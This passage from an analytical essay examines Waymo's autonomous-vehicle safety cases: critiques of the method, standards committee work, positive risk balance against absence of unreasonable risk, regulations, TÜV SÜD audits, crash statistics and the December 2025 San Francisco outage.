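Supporters of safety cases concede part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, but reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, also accepts the point about bias, but replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Britain and Australia rely on a capable regulator to challenge each case, and that Leveson gives too little attention to that role.

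Favarò and colleagues cite Leveson in the 2023 paper and admit that their own format may have the same weakness. They added two columns to the usual table of claims, arguments and evidence, one for the limitations of each argument and one for counter-arguments and the reasons for rejecting them.

They also separated the writers from the people whose work the case describes. Certified safety experts who had not developed or operated Waymo's safety methods led the writing team. The owners of those methods then checked the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer, independent of both groups, looked for bias.

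These measures should catch some errors, especially where an author has misunderstood a method or overstated its coverage. The counter-argument column is a weaker safeguard, because its main purpose is to explain why Waymo rejected alternative approaches. Hawkins proposes a more direct test, in which developers stop after each step of the argument and look for ways it could be wrong. Waymo's reviewers are also internal, so they don't provide the outside challenge that Wilkinson considers essential. However, Waymo (2025) later announced that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited the safety case programme.

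Leveson's other complaint, that engineers can't argue safety into a system after building it, is harder to assess. Waymo's engineers carried out hazard analysis during design, and the 2023 authors count that work as part of the case. But they were still developing the formal case when the company was already carrying passengers without drivers in Arizona and California, and they built it around the methods Waymo had used to approve those services. They argue that this keeps the case faithful to the company's actual practice. It also gives them a reason to conclude that the existing methods are adequate, because finding otherwise would call into question services already on the road.

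## Standards work and outside checks on Waymo's safety programme

No company can decide alone what level of risk society finds unreasonable. Much of the detail is worked out in standards committees, where engineers from rival companies, test laboratories and government agencies agree on terms and methods. Favarò's team contributes Waymo's practice to the documents these committees write, and compares the company's practice with the finished documents. In the 2023 safety case paper, Favarò and colleagues set out to bring Waymo's existing methods into line with outside best practice and to offer their framework to other developers.

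Four standards matter most here:

- UL 4600 covers how to build and assess a safety case for an autonomous product.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the specification was incomplete or the technology wasn't good enough for the conditions.
- ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of a whole automated driving system. The draft that Favarò cited in 2023 called for explicit acceptance criteria for each known source of harm.
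- IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake.

### Her role and the company's

Neither Favarò's 2023 biography for Building Better with Brandon Bartneck nor her summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute names a committee she has sat on. SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels of vehicle automation, did interview her for its podcast in *The Urgency of AV Safety* (2024).

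The standards roles that are easiest to identify belong to Favarò's colleagues. Daniel Smith, a lawyer who managed Waymo's regulatory compliance, helped develop the 2018 and 2021 versions of SAE's automation levels and served on the committee that coordinates SAE's task forces in this area, according to SAE Update (2021). Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research and best practices, coordinates work with industry standards groups, according to Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's *Trent Victor*.

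Victor's presentation *Carefully managing risk as we scale* lists Waymo as participating in more than 20 working groups or committees. It says the company co-authored parts of ISO 5083, took part in revisions of ISO 26262 and leads another IEEE project, P3321. Victor doesn't attribute these roles to individuals.

A committee writing rules for driverless fleets needs people with experience of running them, which few companies have. Those people also stand to gain from a standard their employer already meets. Waymo recruits for standards work, and in a job advert on EV.Careers it prefers candidates who have served on "umbrella committees", which offer a view into several subcommittees at once.

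### Why a better average may not be enough

One dispute in these committees concerns how to compare a driverless car with a human driver. Favarò addressed it in *Exploring the Relationship Between "Positive Risk Balance" and "Absence of Unreasonable Risk"* (2021). Positive risk balance is the requirement that an automated system cause less harm overall than human driving:

R_ADS < R_human

Each R is the total risk of the driving being compared, counting both how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Absence of unreasonable risk has no such formula, and a risk can be unreasonable whether or not human drivers pose a similar one.

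*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that positive risk balance is increasingly favoured over older criteria from other industries, and traces the aims of ISO 5083 to recommendations a German ethics commission made in 2017. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds a margin through a reduction factor greater than 1. With a factor of 2, the system's risk could be at most half that of human drivers. The framework excludes collisions that other people cause by misconduct and that the system can't prevent.

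The formula's result depends on choices like that one and on which human drivers the analyst uses for comparison. An average driver is an easier benchmark than a careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

Crash rates also depend on which events are counted. In *Interpreting Safety Outcomes*, Favarò and colleagues discuss Waymo's first million miles without a person at the wheel. The cars were involved in 20 contacts of any kind, but only two were comparable to those in a national database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. An analyst could therefore report either 20 events per million miles or two, and would need a different human benchmark for each.

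Favarò and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a "credibility paradox". Waymo's sensors record very minor contacts, so the company has plenty of data on them, but human drivers often don't report theirs. The paper cites estimates that police receive no report of 59.7 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 24.3 per cent of crashes that injure someone. For property-damage crashes, that makes the true number about 2.5 times the recorded one. Records of serious human crashes are much better, but a driverless fleet has so few serious crashes that its rate is uncertain.

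Waymo tries to narrow the gap by using dash-cam data on ordinary drivers and studying minor collisions that could have been serious in slightly different circumstances. It also compares crashes by type and severity instead of relying on one total, which can be badly misleading because it counts a scraped bumper the same as a fatal collision. UL's standards organisation, which publishes UL 4600, gives totals of this kind on its *Autonomous Vehicles* page, with 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for conventional ones.

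Even with perfect measurement, there would be a second problem, because a fleet can reduce total injuries while increasing the risk to one group. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people over a certain distance, 90 in cars and 10 on bicycles. A driverless fleet covers the same distance and injures 70 people, 50 in cars and 20 on bicycles. If the injuries are equally severe, the fleet has a positive risk balance because total injuries have fallen by 30 per cent, even though the risk to cyclists has doubled.

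Koopman and Widen, a safety engineer and a law professor, would therefore make positive risk balance one criterion among several. They would also require companies not to shift risk onto vulnerable groups or let their vehicles drive in ways that would count as negligent for a human driver. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they examine an industry report that defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but seems to adopt positive risk balance as its objective. They point out that the report could explain the link between the two more clearly.

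Favarò's position is close to theirs. She and her colleagues accept that a comparison with human crash rates can support a decision to put cars on the road, and they cite her 2021 paper. They don't consider the comparison sufficient, so Waymo also judges individual events.

Acting on this objection to averages can leave more people injured overall. In the invented example, a regulator who bans the fleet protects 10 cyclists, but 40 more people in cars are injured. The wider standard allows reviewers to weigh that trade-off but includes no rule for doing so, and a company could use the vagueness to excuse a poor result. It makes sense to treat a better average as a minimum and to require a specific justification wherever results get worse for one group or situation.

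### How European and UN rules combine the two

European regulators have mostly written the human comparison into the definition of unreasonable risk. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), Nolte, Brettin and colleagues compared four sets of rules as they stood early that year. The table adds the UN's newer global rules, as worded in the January 2026 draft.

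| Rules | Systems covered | Comparison with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3, with a driver as backup | No more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Level 4, with no driver needed in set conditions | The same, judged for the system's own operating conditions |
| German implementing rules | Mainly level 4 | In one clause, no significant danger beyond that of local traffic; in another, safer than human-driven vehicles |
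| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Levels 3 to 5 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers |
| UN global rules, 2026 | Automated driving systems generally | At least the level of a competent and careful driver |

The German rules are the least consistent. They set two different human benchmarks, and also require the authorities to withdraw a permit if a danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Nolte and colleagues point out that, read literally, this would ban driverless cars, since some risk always remains. They find the UN and EU rules clearer, but criticise them for not defining safety or risk, which leaves developers unsure how to handle anything beyond accident statistics. The British law goes a little further by also treating breaking traffic rules and inconveniencing the public as kinds of harm.

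The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the global rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft required both freedom from unreasonable risk and meeting the human benchmark, according to the same outlet's earlier report. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and credible test environments, and must keep monitoring and reporting how their cars perform, according to UN News (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft relied on a safety case instead of a single performance figure.

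That is close to the approach Waymo has promoted. In the United States, however, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulators begin by having manufacturers certify their own safety cases too. In February 2026 its chief safety officer asked Congress to require a documented safety case from every manufacturer (Peña 2026, *Written Testimony*). Until Congress or regulators require outside review, American companies can largely choose what they let auditors examine.

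### What TÜV SÜD reviewed

Waymo has voluntarily opened three programmes to review by TÜV SÜD, a certification company. The first review, announced in December 2024, covered how Waymo works with police, firefighters and paramedics. TÜV SÜD used AVSC-I-01-2024 as the benchmark, which is guidance from an industry consortium that operates under SAE. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests, which confirmed that the car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene.

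Favarò said in the announcement that Waymo had spent years "informing industry best practices and integrating them into the policies and procedures" behind its deployments. This accurately describes her team's job, and also points to a weakness in the review. If Waymo helps shape the guidance, meeting it shows that the company follows practices it already favoured. The guidance can still be good, since rivals have to agree to it, but it is a less demanding test than one written by a regulator or a critic.

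In November 2025 Waymo announced two more audits. To audit the safety case programme, TÜV SÜD read the company's policies on writing claims and finding evidence, then interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. It found that the programme followed the consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for structured arguments of this kind.

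The other audit covered remote assistance, in which a remote worker gives a car information about a confusing scene while the car keeps driving itself. The auditors spent several days on site and used the consortium's best practice on remote assistance as their benchmark. Victor's presentation lists Waymo as co-author of the consortium's "RA" definitions, where "RA" probably means remote assistance.

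Neither announcement identifies who commissioned or paid for the reviews. Waymo describes independent audits as a fundamental part of its safety strategy, so it presumably arranged the reviews.

An audit of a safety case programme can establish that Waymo requires evidence for each claim and that staff follow the procedure, but it doesn't certify that the cars are safe. Certifying the cars would require judging whether the evidence is strong enough. That judgement needs a pass mark, and Waymo hasn't published its targets. Waymo also makes the release decision internally. According to Peña's testimony, the members of the Safety Board are the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the company's co-chief executives.

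### The record on the road

Crash rates provide a check on the programme that doesn't depend on Waymo's paperwork. By February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Peña's testimony compares Waymo's cars with human drivers over the same distance, in the same cities and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death, a fifth as many causing any injury, and a twelfth as many injuring a pedestrian.

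The pedestrian figure is evidence against the pattern in the invented example, at least for people on foot. A separate analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, estimated that Waymo's cars reduced property damage claims by 88 per cent and bodily injury claims by 92 per cent.

These results are strong evidence of a positive risk balance. They also suggest that releases that met the criterion for predicted collision risk have not been worse than human drivers on average. They can't show how accurate the predictions were, because Favarò and colleagues give no forecast rates in their 2025 paper to compare with the results.

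Federal investigations into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses concern compliance with the rules of the road, which is a separate criterion in the 2025 paper. To apply it, engineers first turn each traffic rule into a testable requirement. The software must then reach a minimum score in groups of test scenarios. For the behaviours they have prioritised, engineers also compare the software's expected rate of violations with a target.

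A failure could start at any of those steps. Engineers might misread a state's law, test too few kinds of bus stop, or set a target that allows too many violations. Each mistake needs a different remedy, so a software fix alone wouldn't show whether the criterion needs changing.

The power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a problem that can easily go unnoticed in rates per mile. The outage affected nearly a third of the city and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars sat at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

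In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others retrieved it. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car. The company cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

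The 1,593 stops might barely change the rates that Waymo checks under its impeded progress criterion if they were spread over a year of driving. They caused harm because they happened together, in one part of a city that was already in difficulty. They happened together because all the cars depended on the same group of remote workers. A useful criterion would also limit how many cars can stop at once from a shared cause.

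The separate reviews of operational and incident readiness, mentioned in the 2025 paper but outside its twelve criteria, may be the better place for such a limit. Since the failure, Waymo has added an alert for sudden surges in help requests and a way to mark a blacked-out area so that cars send fewer of them. The failure came about a month after Waymo announced that its remote assistance programme had passed the TÜV SÜD audit. The auditors had examined training and working practices, and Waymo didn't mention in its announcement any test of whether the remote team could cope with a citywide emergency.
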